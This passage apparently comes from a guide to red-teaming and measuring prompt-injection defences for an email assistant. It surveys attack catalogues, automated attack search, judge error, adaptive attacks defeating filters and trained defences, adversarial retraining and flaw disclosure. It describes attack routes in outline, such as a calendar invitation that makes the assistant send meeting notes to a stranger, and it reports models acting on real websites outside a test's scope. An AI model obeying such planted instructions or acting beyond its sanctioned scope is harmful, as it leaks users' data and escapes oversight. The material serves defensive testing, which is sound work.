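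The catalogues also have gaps. Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes containing 1,488 categories and found no category that required adding a seventh class to PIAtlas. Of the 29 schemes they compared most closely, only eight had a category for structural spoofing. ATLAS had one, but NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP list did not. About three-quarters of the competition entries used the method. A team working only from OWASP's categories could easily forget to test for spoofing with forged labels.

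### What a full set of ticks does not prove

Companies often show their coverage of ATT&CK as a coloured grid, with green for techniques they can detect and red for those they can't. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) examines what "covered" means in such a grid. A detection rule may carry a technique's label but catch only one of several ways to perform it, or miss it some of the time. The records it relies on may also lack the detail to tell an attack from normal activity. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports a study of 144 detection rules for Windows in which the labels alone did not show the depth or quality of coverage. In another study, based on the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, a high share of techniques counted as covered, which hid gaps of this kind.

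The same problem affects a grid for the email assistant. Suppose the rows are PIAtlas's six classes and the columns are five places for planted text: the sender's name, subject, body, attachments and invitations. The testers write one attack for each of the 30 cells, run it ten times, and mark the cell green if the attack fails every time.

Even if all 30 cells are green, the result is weak evidence of safety. If an attack fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Each cell also tests only one piece of text, though its class may contain dozens of sub-techniques. The grid tests classes one at a time, although most benchmark attacks combine them. It also leaves out the user with an account, who can jailbreak the model over several messages or bypass it to reach the mail server. It doesn't test methods that no catalogue has recorded yet.

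Adding more attacks may not help if they are all alike. A convenient way to check would be to have software group similar attacks and count the groups. Damianakis and Psounis tried something close to this. They used a model that converts text into numbers, instructed it to represent how each attack was built, then grouped the results. Within one benchmark, two templates with the same techniques fell into the same group 98% of the time, compared with 39% for templates with different techniques.

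Across benchmarks, though, the software grouped templates with identical techniques together in only 0.3% of pairs, well below the 15% for random pairs. Each benchmark's wording still strongly influenced the grouping. The software could therefore classify a set of tests from several benchmarks as varied even if they repeat the same few methods.

An empty cell is more informative than a green one, because it shows that nobody tried that attack. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks report the share of their attacks in each class, so that these gaps are visible. They also recommend several distinct attacks per class, extra ones for the three neglected classes (obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion), and a separate set of attacks from adaptive attackers. For the email assistant, each green cell should at least include the text of the attack, the number of runs, and the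 versions of the model and guardrail, so that testers can repeat the test after an upgrade.

### Rules of engagement and isolation

Sinha and colleagues recommend rules of engagement in which the owner defines the scope, the attackers to imitate and the results it wants. The owner also gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and lets them publish flaws after a grace period. The testers contribute their experience, stay within the limits and report what they find. Both sides agree beforehand who will handle disclosure. Testers find more of whatever the rules direct them towards, so these choices affect the results.

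Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. The company that sells the email assistant rents the model, so its permission covers only its own software. A test that tries to get forbidden answers out of the model may break the AI developer's terms and get the account suspended. The rules should therefore include written permission from the developer and from any outside mail service the tests will use. If the work involves disturbing material, the rules should also limit how much each tester sees and provide for support afterwards.

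Ordinary rules of engagement apply to people, so when the target is an agent, the model may act outside the agreed scope even if the testers follow every rule. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had acted on real websites during evaluations.

The test environment has to keep the model away from real websites. Instructing the model to avoid them is not enough, for the same reason that an instruction in the system prompt can't safely replace a permission check. For the email assistant, the testers can use invented mailboxes and a mail server that records outgoing messages without delivering them. They can also use copies of the websites the model needs and block all other network connections. The team also needs a way to stop a run at once, someone who reads the logs during tests, and a list of people to call if something gets out of the test environment.

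But isolation makes the tests less realistic. EchoLeak carried data out through a Microsoft Teams service that the browser policy allowed, so a sealed copy of the product without that service would have seemed safe. The testers should list every outside service the real assistant can reach and build a stand-in for each. If they can't imitate a service well enough, the owner can permit a short, supervised test of the live system, using invented data and an address the testers control.

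## Automated search and the measurement of success

Testers can make thousands of attempts on an isolated copy of the email assistant without harming anyone. Few teams can write that many attacks by hand, so they often use software to generate the attacks and judge which ones worked. Errors in judging the results can make a safe system look vulnerable or hide a real vulnerability.

### Fuzzing programs and prompts

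Fuzzing means testing a program with many random or altered inputs. In 1990, Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So used little more than random characters to crash between a quarter and a third of the utility programs on each version of Unix they tested.

Modern fuzzers work in a loop. To test the code that opens PDF attachments for the email assistant, a fuzzer would:

1. start with a few valid PDF files
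2. change one of them, for instance by deleting some bytes
3. run the code on the changed file
4. check whether the code crashed
5. keep the changed file if it made the program run code that no earlier file had reached, then return to step 2.

The last step greatly reduces the number of guesses needed. Suppose a program continues only if a file starts with four particular bytes. A random guess at all four is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks one byte at a time, and the fuzzer keeps each file that passes one more check, it needs about 256 guesses per byte on average, or roughly 1,000 in total.

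Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on language models as a similar loop:

| Step | Fuzzing a program | Searching for prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Valid files | Known attacks or simple first attempts |
| Change | Random edits | New wording, often from another language model |
| Run | The program | The model, or the whole application |
| Check | Did it crash? | Did a judge count the attack as a success? |
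| Keep | Files that reach new code | Texts that come closer to the goal, or differ from those already kept |

Partial progress is harder to measure with prompts than in fuzzing. A fuzzer records which code each file reached, but someone attacking a rented model usually sees only its answer. A yes-or-no judgment would give the search no guidance until its first success, so Nasr and colleagues had a second model rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

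### Why blind search fails

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ different 50-token texts. A computer that had tested a billion texts a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

The number of possible texts is an obstacle to random search only because working attacks are rare. If one text in fifty worked, a random search would soon find one. Nearly all random strings of tokens are gibberish, however, and even among the distinct texts that people wrote for two injection contests, only about 2% succeeded. If as many as 10²⁰⁰ of the possible texts worked, a random search would still find one only once in 10⁵⁰ tries.

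Starting from known attacks helps, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that a search that makes small changes to these attacks will stay close to them. They conjecture that attacks built in the same way cluster together, and that such a search rarely crosses the gaps between clusters. If so, testers should start from several types of attack and count types as well as successes, since many successes may be the same attack repeated, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

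### A judge in place of a crash

A fuzzer can usually detect a crash because the operating system reports it. But a language model keeps running after it gives a dangerous answer, so a person, a short program or another language model has to judge whether the attack worked.

A program is the best way to measure success when the attacker's goal is an action. AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, automatically checks whether the agent carried out the planted task. But when Nasr and colleagues ran a contest on AgentDojo, this check was sometimes wrong, so people had to rule on appeals. Judging text is harder, because an answer can sound dangerous but contain nothing usable. Researchers often give this job to a language model with a written marking scheme.

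A small error rate can ruin the result. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge recognises every real success but also wrongly flags 2% of the failures. This is what 10,000 attempts would produce on average:

| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Real failures | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 298 | 9,702 | 10,000 |

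Of the 298 reported successes, 198 (two thirds) are false. The testers would report an attack success rate of 3%, three times the true figure. If the attack succeeded half the time, the same judge would add only 100 false successes to 5,000 real ones. A judge that worked well on the weak models of a few years ago can therefore report mostly false successes on a model that almost never fails.

Testers can correct the total if they know how often the judge errs. Let q be the reported success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The true rate p is then:

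p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 2.98%, s = 100% and f = 2%, this gives a true rate of 1%. When the true rate is this low, a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If f were 2.5%, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%. The correction also doesn't show which of the 298 flagged answers were harmful. Testers can find out by reading all 298, which takes far less time than reading all 10,000. If the judge may also miss successful attacks, the testers should read a random sample of the answers it didn't flag.

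Automated search makes the problem worse because it selects whatever scores well, including answers the judge scores wrongly. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, they found through search that repeating a string many times raised the score. The score reflected the model's tendency to echo repeated text, which had little to do with the defence. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand. The judge's error rate may therefore be much higher on answers found by search than on ordinary answers.

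### Successes over repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts, about 50% in 35, and 87% in 100. The same calculation applies to a judge's mistakes. If a system never fails but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers, 100 attempts will still produce at least one reported success 87% of the time.

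Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can be misleading. Suppose attempts succeed 4% of the time on half the tasks in a test and never on the other half. The average success rate is again 2%, but 100 attempts on each task would break only about 49% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to show a similar pattern. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card of February 2026 gives a 17.8% success rate for one prompt injection attempt when the model used a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, at least one of twenty would succeed 98% of the time. The measured rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts, so some of the attacks or tasks were probably much harder than others.

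Attackers who learn from each failure shift the figure in the opposite direction, since their tenth attempt may be better than their first. Testers who want to know what happens after 100 attempts should therefore make 100 attempts on each task. They should also say whether their success rate is a share of attempts or of tasks. If they try ten tasks 100 times each and get 20 successes, all on the same task, the success rate is 2% of attempts but 10% of tasks.

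A search that finds no successful attacks does not show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard, 300 failures still allow a true rate near 1%. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried.

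### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The limits of fixed attacks are the subject of *The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, whose authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For five of them, the results were:

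| Defence | Earlier result | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the data | 3.1% or less for its two stronger forms | Above 95% |
| StruQ | 2% or less for hand-written attacks | Success in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions | 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks | 96% |
| Circuit breakers, which interrupt harmful answers | 3.8% on average for single messages | 100% |
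| Data Sentinel, which checks whether the data disrupts a test task | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |

RPO, which adds optimised text to the system prompt, failed against 98% of adaptive jailbreaks. Benchmarks and definitions of success differed between defences, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

The AgentDojo results are easier to compare because Nasr and colleagues tested several defences on the same models, using 80 pairs of tasks, each with a user's task and a planted task. Their automated search could query the system up to 800 times per pair. In the table below, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the fetched data, and MELON reruns the agent with a different request to see whether it takes the same actions. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters.

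| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | User tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
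| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a useless filter tested with them on that model would have received a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it. Some of this apparent security may therefore come from blocking harmless text, and might disappear if the filter were tuned to block less.

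The search had advantages that many attackers lack. It received each filter's verdict and, where available, its confidence score, whereas a stranger who emails the assistant may never get a reply. Knowledge of the defence raised the search's success rate against a Llama model with MELON from 76% to 95%. Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether anyone could break the defences, rather than how much effort it would take. That effort also matters to a company deciding which defence to buy, and it was often low. When the search succeeded, it typically needed 13 queries against undefended Gemini and 46 against Gemini with PIGuard.

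Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because planted text can't add actions to a fixed plan, so the search would have been bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on filters, marking or training, but they provide little evidence about designs that restrict what the agent can do. Nasr and colleagues also accept that no experiment can prove a defence secure. A serious attempt to break it can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

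### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but they didn't know which defence, if any, was present. They beat all 40 challenges.

People and an automated search both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them might attack the same combination, while the search had one run. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A company with one skilled tester shouldn't expect to match the whole group, and would probably do better with both a tester and a search than with either alone.

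Success per attempt is a poor way to compare defences in a contest. With spotlighting, 43.7% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, against 28.8% without it. Spotlighting may not have caused the higher rate. Different people may have tried each version, some may have practised on one before the other, and a few people resubmitting a working attack could have raised the rate. With MELON, success per attempt on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, but people still found attacks that worked.

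### How instructions change the result

Two teams can test the same model for the same harm and get different results because their instructions differed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, such as length, time limits and how precisely they named the harm. They ranged from a single line to several hundred words.

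The researchers then tested the effect with an AI attacker. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only the general kind of harm, while the most detailed named a specific harm. For each version, the same attacking model produced 100 attacks and refined them against each of five open models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A single judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counted as a success.

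| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harm | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for detail combine opposite trends. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and loss of autonomy, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the general category and 5.3% when they named one specific danger. The model may have recognised the specific request more easily. A team told to look only for that danger could have reported GLM-5.2 as much safer than a team with a broader brief would have.

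Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so they have good evidence that these caused the differences. The evidence for the other features is weaker. Examples and definitions varied only across the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in many other ways. The evidence on length is weak for a similar reason, and the ranking of short and long instructions reversed once the statistical model accounted for other differences.

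Switching to another target model typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and switching to another kind of harm by about 1.24. Feffer and colleagues conclude that what a team looks for matters nearly as much as which model it tests. That may not hold for a wider range of models. The main patterns recurred when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target, but no people took part, and the original instructions were for human testers. Their advice to publish the instructions with the results is sound either way, because a reader can't otherwise tell whether a low success rate reflects a safe model or narrow instructions.

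### Figures from 2026

Laboratories and contest organisers now publish many success rates, but these often measure different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results from jailbreak tests and from a public contest in November. VentureBeat's figures come from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) took others from Anthropic's June report on Fable 5.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts | Success rate |
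|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks for help with chemical weapons (Gray Swan) | A private set of attacks | One | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Jailbreaks for help with biological weapons (Gray Swan) | A private set of attacks | One | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%, GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
| Public contest, 16 to 27 November (Gray Swan) | People | Successes per message sent | From 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
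| Injections through a graphical interface (VentureBeat) | Anthropic's own test | One, then 200 | Claude Opus 4.6: 17.8%, then 78.6% |
| Injections during coding (Digital Applied) | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | Claude Fable 5 0.41%, Claude Opus 4.8 2.09% |

Models in the same row faced the same test, so comparing them is reasonable, although small gaps may be due to chance. Comparing results across rows is not reasonable because the tests differ. For example, the 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra comes from people sending messages in a contest, while the 0.41% for Fable 5 comes from adaptive injections against a coding agent.

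The contest's success rate also depends on how Gray Swan counts attempts and on who took part. Each message is an attempt, so a jailbreak that takes eight messages counts as one success in eight. Gray Swan lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, apparently for this contest, and only 1,179 of those people ever succeeded. The success rate against the same models would probably have been higher if only those 1,179 people had taken part.

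The figure of 0.41% for Fable 5 is ambiguous. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the attacks failed in almost all scenarios. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, an attack would succeed within 200 attempts more than half the time in a typical scenario. Either way, the figure is lower than the one for Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 doesn't do better on every test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 against malicious attacks on agents.

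The setting can affect an attack's success more than the choice of model does. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, though by the 3/n rule the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. In the graphical interface, attackers got through in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, even with extra safeguards. Neither setting closely resembles an email assistant, so a company that sells one can't rely on either figure.

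OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The second score matters more for the email assistant, because it receives strangers' text as fetched data. If the score means that 2.87% of single attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 emails. If the score already allows for many attempts, the model is far stronger. Nobody can rank GPT-6 Sol against the Claude models without knowing the number of attempts and the kind of attacker.

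The cost of breaking a model is another measure of its security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that failed its tests, each cost less than $300 to break. A price is easier than a percentage to compare with what an attacker could gain, but it will fall as attack tools improve.

*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the company's first contest opened in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The leading models have since become much harder to break, and attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people can do the work. A falling success rate in public contests may therefore partly reflect a change in who takes part. In October 2026, Gray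 Swan opened a contest on indirect prompt injection, with $300,000 in prizes funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

### A measurement plan for the email assistant

Testers of the email assistant could start with 20 scenarios, each pairing a request from the owner with an attacker's goal. An adaptive search makes up to 100 attempts at each scenario. The testers record the first attempt that succeeds, then report in how many scenarios the search succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. A single average over all attempts would hide whether the successes came from one weak scenario.

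Where possible, the attacker's goal should be one that a program can check. If the goal is to steal a document, the test succeeds when the document's canary token arrives at an address the testers control. Goals such as a misleading summary require a judge model, which the testers should first try on answers with known labels. If the judge wrongly flags none of 300 harmless answers, its false-positive rate could still be near 1%. At that rate, if only 1% of attacks truly succeed, about half the successes it reports would be false. People should therefore read every answer it flags.

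The testers should also rerun every successful attack in a fresh copy of the assistant. A search that tries thousands of texts will keep some that succeeded by luck, so a text that worked on its only attempt may work just one time in twenty. Fifty further runs, not counting the first success, would give a fair estimate of its success rate. Even an attack that works 5% of the time is a real flaw, because a stranger can send the same email to twenty customers.

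## Repair and disclosure of the flaws that tests find

Suppose testers find that an instruction in a calendar invitation makes an email assistant send its owner's meeting notes to a stranger. Software companies normally respond to a flaw by fixing its cause, looking for variants, and adding a regression test, which repeats the attack on every later version to check that the flaw stays fixed. They then disclose the flaw to the people it affects. Every step is harder with a language model, because developers can often reproduce a failure without knowing its cause.

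### Where to make the repair

The company behind the assistant can fix part of the problem in ordinary code. If the application withholds the sending tool while the assistant reads invitations, this theft fails whatever the invitation contains. The company could also have the guardrail check invitations, or add a warning to the system prompt, but both leave the decision to a model.

Only the developer of the underlying model can retrain it. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer collects attacks that worked and trains the model to complete the user's task despite them. Retraining adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage unrelated abilities. It can also teach the model to resist one wording of an attack but not others.

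### Training on 7,132 attacks or 4,282

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bigger collection of attacks makes a better training set. It used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each is a language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when its planted text makes the target carry out the attacker's task. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the same 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282.

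The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it only if it finished the user's task and ignored the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three new attacks, one fixed and two that revised their text after each failure. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection in 11.

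They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method, in which the model learns to copy what it did when the data contained no attack. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column gives the results for attacks collected with the researchers' own system, PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
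|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but in two of those the gap was only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 is not conclusive. If both copies were equally easy to hijack and the tasks were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. A second training run might also give a different result.

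The 40 tasks weren't typical either, because the researchers chose ones on which simpler attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B. They limited the set because running both searches on all 420 tasks could have taken up to 209,160 runs for each defence. Zorz therefore advises treating the results as a stress test on known weak spots. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that more successful attacks always make a better training set, but it doesn't show that they usually make a worse one.

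### The same trick in new words

He and colleagues blame the result partly on mode collapse, in which an attack tool keeps using one trick that works. For example, it may reuse, in task after task, the claim that the user's request is already complete. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist a few tricks very well but remain vulnerable to most others.

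To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack diverted the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm reduced the descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another language model then rated how well these techniques explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising after the second of nine rounds, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

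PIPETTE's attack tool earns an extra reward for a new technique. Let S be 1 if an attack works and 0 if it fails, and let E be the rating of how well the known techniques explain it. Then:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

A reworded version of an old technique has an E near 1 and receives almost no reward. The system updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the tool can't gain reward by returning to an earlier technique.

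On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299, and still gave the strongest defence, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. Lack of variety fits the results as an explanation, but He and colleagues don't establish that it was the only cause. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement, and the model that rated the attacks also guided PIPETTE's search.

According to *AutoPI* (2026), the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 also rewards new manipulation techniques, though Google hasn't published how many techniques the system covers.

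### Keeping the agent useful

Retraining also made the agents worse at ordinary work. The original Llama model completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's tasks when no attack was present. It completed 15.5% after training by copying with RL-Hammer's attacks, and 16.5% after the same training with PISmith's. A likely reason is that the model had learned to stop whenever the data contained anything that looked like a command.

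PIPETTE's second half tries to prevent this. It trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's request. It also scores every token, because a single pass or fail for a whole task doesn't show which step went wrong. During training, the developers know which text is the attack, so they can compare the model's behaviour under two instructions. For a token y in a context C:

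score(y) = log [ P(y | C, told to ignore the attack) / P(y | C, told to obey it) ]

Training makes the model more likely to produce tokens with high scores and less likely to produce those with low scores. After training with this method, Llama completed 41.2% of the ordinary tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 64.9%, up from 61.9% before training.

The full system also did well against the two searches, which had about 250 attempts at each of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE reduced the number of tasks in which the stronger search hijacked GPT-OSS-20B from 37 to four. On a larger Qwen model, the number fell from 28 to two, compared with 12 for SecOPD, a rival training method. But the Qwen model completed only 90% of the users' tasks during these attacks, instead of 97.5%.

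These searches were weaker than those some real attackers would run. A small model wrote the attacks, and its instructions contained nothing about PIPETTE. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for them. The practice tasks came from a benchmark that extends AgentDojo and shares some of its tools, so the test was not entirely new to the agent. PIPETTE also goes through only one round of attack and training, which can't reveal weaknesses that the retraining creates.

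### Looking for variants

When programmers find one unchecked file name, they can search the code for others. A model has no code of this kind to search, so testers vary the attack instead. In *Maatphor*, Salem, Paverd and Köpf (2023) built an early tool for this, meant to let defenders test a proposed fix against variants of an attack as well as the original. They compared the problem to that of antivirus software, which can recognise one piece of malware but miss a slightly altered copy.

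The tool takes a known injection and works out its goal, or the tester supplies the goal. A language model writes a variant, the tool tries it on the target five times, and the success rate guides the next variant. The researchers tried three goals against GPT-3.5: making the model deny that Einstein won a Nobel prize, promote a fraudulent link, and write like a pirate. The three original injections never worked. For every goal, the tool found variants within 40 rounds that worked at least 60% of the time.

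With five trials, 60% means three successes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Picking the best of many variants also favours lucky ones. Still, the study shows why repeating an old attack is a poor check on a repair. All three original attacks had failed, so a tester who tried only those would have missed the weakness. Small changes had a large effect in the fraud test, where the best variant succeeded 20% of the time when the tool worked out the goal itself and 100% of the time after the researchers rephrased the goal.

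For the calendar flaw, testers should vary more than the instruction's wording. They can put it in an email or attachment, delay it until the owner's next message, or have it ask the assistant to delete a meeting instead of sending notes. If the company only withheld the sending tool, the deletion would still work.

### Regression tests that can fail by luck

An ordinary regression test runs once and passes or fails. *CWE-1427*, the entry on prompt injection in MITRE's public list of software weaknesses, instead advises testers to run each case several times and to test again whenever the model or its weights change. The company that sells the email assistant rents its model and may not control when it changes, so it should run the tests before every upgrade.

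A test needs enough runs to catch an attack that still works occasionally. If a repair lowers the calendar attack's success rate from 30% to 5%, the attack will fail in all ten runs of a test about 60% of the time, and the flaw will look fixed. But a rule that allows no successes can cause false alarms. If the true rate stays at 1%, sixty runs will contain at least one success about 45% of the time, and the company may blame an upgrade that changed nothing. It is better to compare the new version's success rate with the old one's, using enough runs to tell them apart.

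The test set should contain the original attack, some variants, and harmless invitations that the assistant ought to handle normally. The testers should keep some variants from whoever makes the repair, because if the developer trains the model on all of them, passing the test may show only that the model learned those examples. A fix in ordinary code is easier to check because the result doesn't depend on the model. If the application withholds the sending tool, one attempted call shows whether the block works.

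### A class of weakness or a single flaw

Security specialists list types of flaws separately from individual flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes types, such as SQL injection. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) numbers each known flaw in a particular product, so that everyone can tell which versions it affects and whether a repair exists.

CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside text in a way that stops the model from telling that text apart from the developer's instructions. MITRE rates cleaning the input as a highly effective remedy, which is optimistic for an email assistant because emails have no fixed format to check against. In MITRE's example, the application expects only a short code in a fixed format and can reject everything else. MITRE also notes that indirect injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause, so the calendar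 flaw might not belong in this class.

Some individual flaws fit the system well. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists one in GitLab, a service for software developers, that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private report. A tester found it through a bug bounty, and GitLab repaired it in three numbered updates. In November 2026, Amazon disclosed a flaw in its coding service Kiro Web that depended partly on which of several models the agent was running. Amazon repaired the service.

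Few flaws have such a record. *CWE-1427*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, listed 32 in early December 2026. One of these, in an IBM operating system, appears unrelated to language models, so even this small count is unreliable.

The low count partly reflects what companies choose to include. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. Amazon did assign one to the Kiro flaw, although that flaw also required no action from customers. NVIDIA argues that models themselves don't fit the CVE system, because most attacks exploit the way a model is expected to work, with a possible exception for models deliberately sabotaged in training. A working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications rather than models.

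Sinha and colleagues propose treating weaknesses that nobody can patch as classes, and each specific form of them as a separate vulnerability. For example, "models may follow instructions in fetched data" would be a class that stays open, while "this assistant lets an invitation trigger the sending tool" would be a flaw that the company can close. This division is sensible because closing the specific flaw doesn't suggest that the whole class is solved, but it needs a rule about what counts as a separate flaw. If every wording counted, PISmith's collection alone could require 7,132 identifiers. Counting routes through a product, such as from an invitation to the sending tool, would give a shorter list that developers could act on.

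### Spectre and the internet's routing protocol

Cybersecurity already has flaws that nobody can fully repair, and Sinha and colleagues give two examples. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors, which save time by predicting what they will have to do next. These predictions can leave traces that reveal secret data. The Border Gateway Protocol directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. In its basic form, it doesn't verify networks' claims about which addresses they can reach, and too much equipment depends on the protocol to replace it.

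In both cases, defenders patch particular exploits where they can, add safeguards that make attacks harder, and use several layers of protection. The same approach makes sense for models, especially if a full repair is impossible. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show that a successful prompt is easy to find, so making the search harder still helps.

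The comparison is weaker for how defenders choose safeguards. Engineers know why the processor flaw Spectre works and can change code that exposes a secret. Networks can publish signed records of who may announce which internet addresses, and other networks can use an exact rule to reject false claims. Retraining a language model provides no such rule, and the nearest equivalent for an email assistant is a restriction written in ordinary code.

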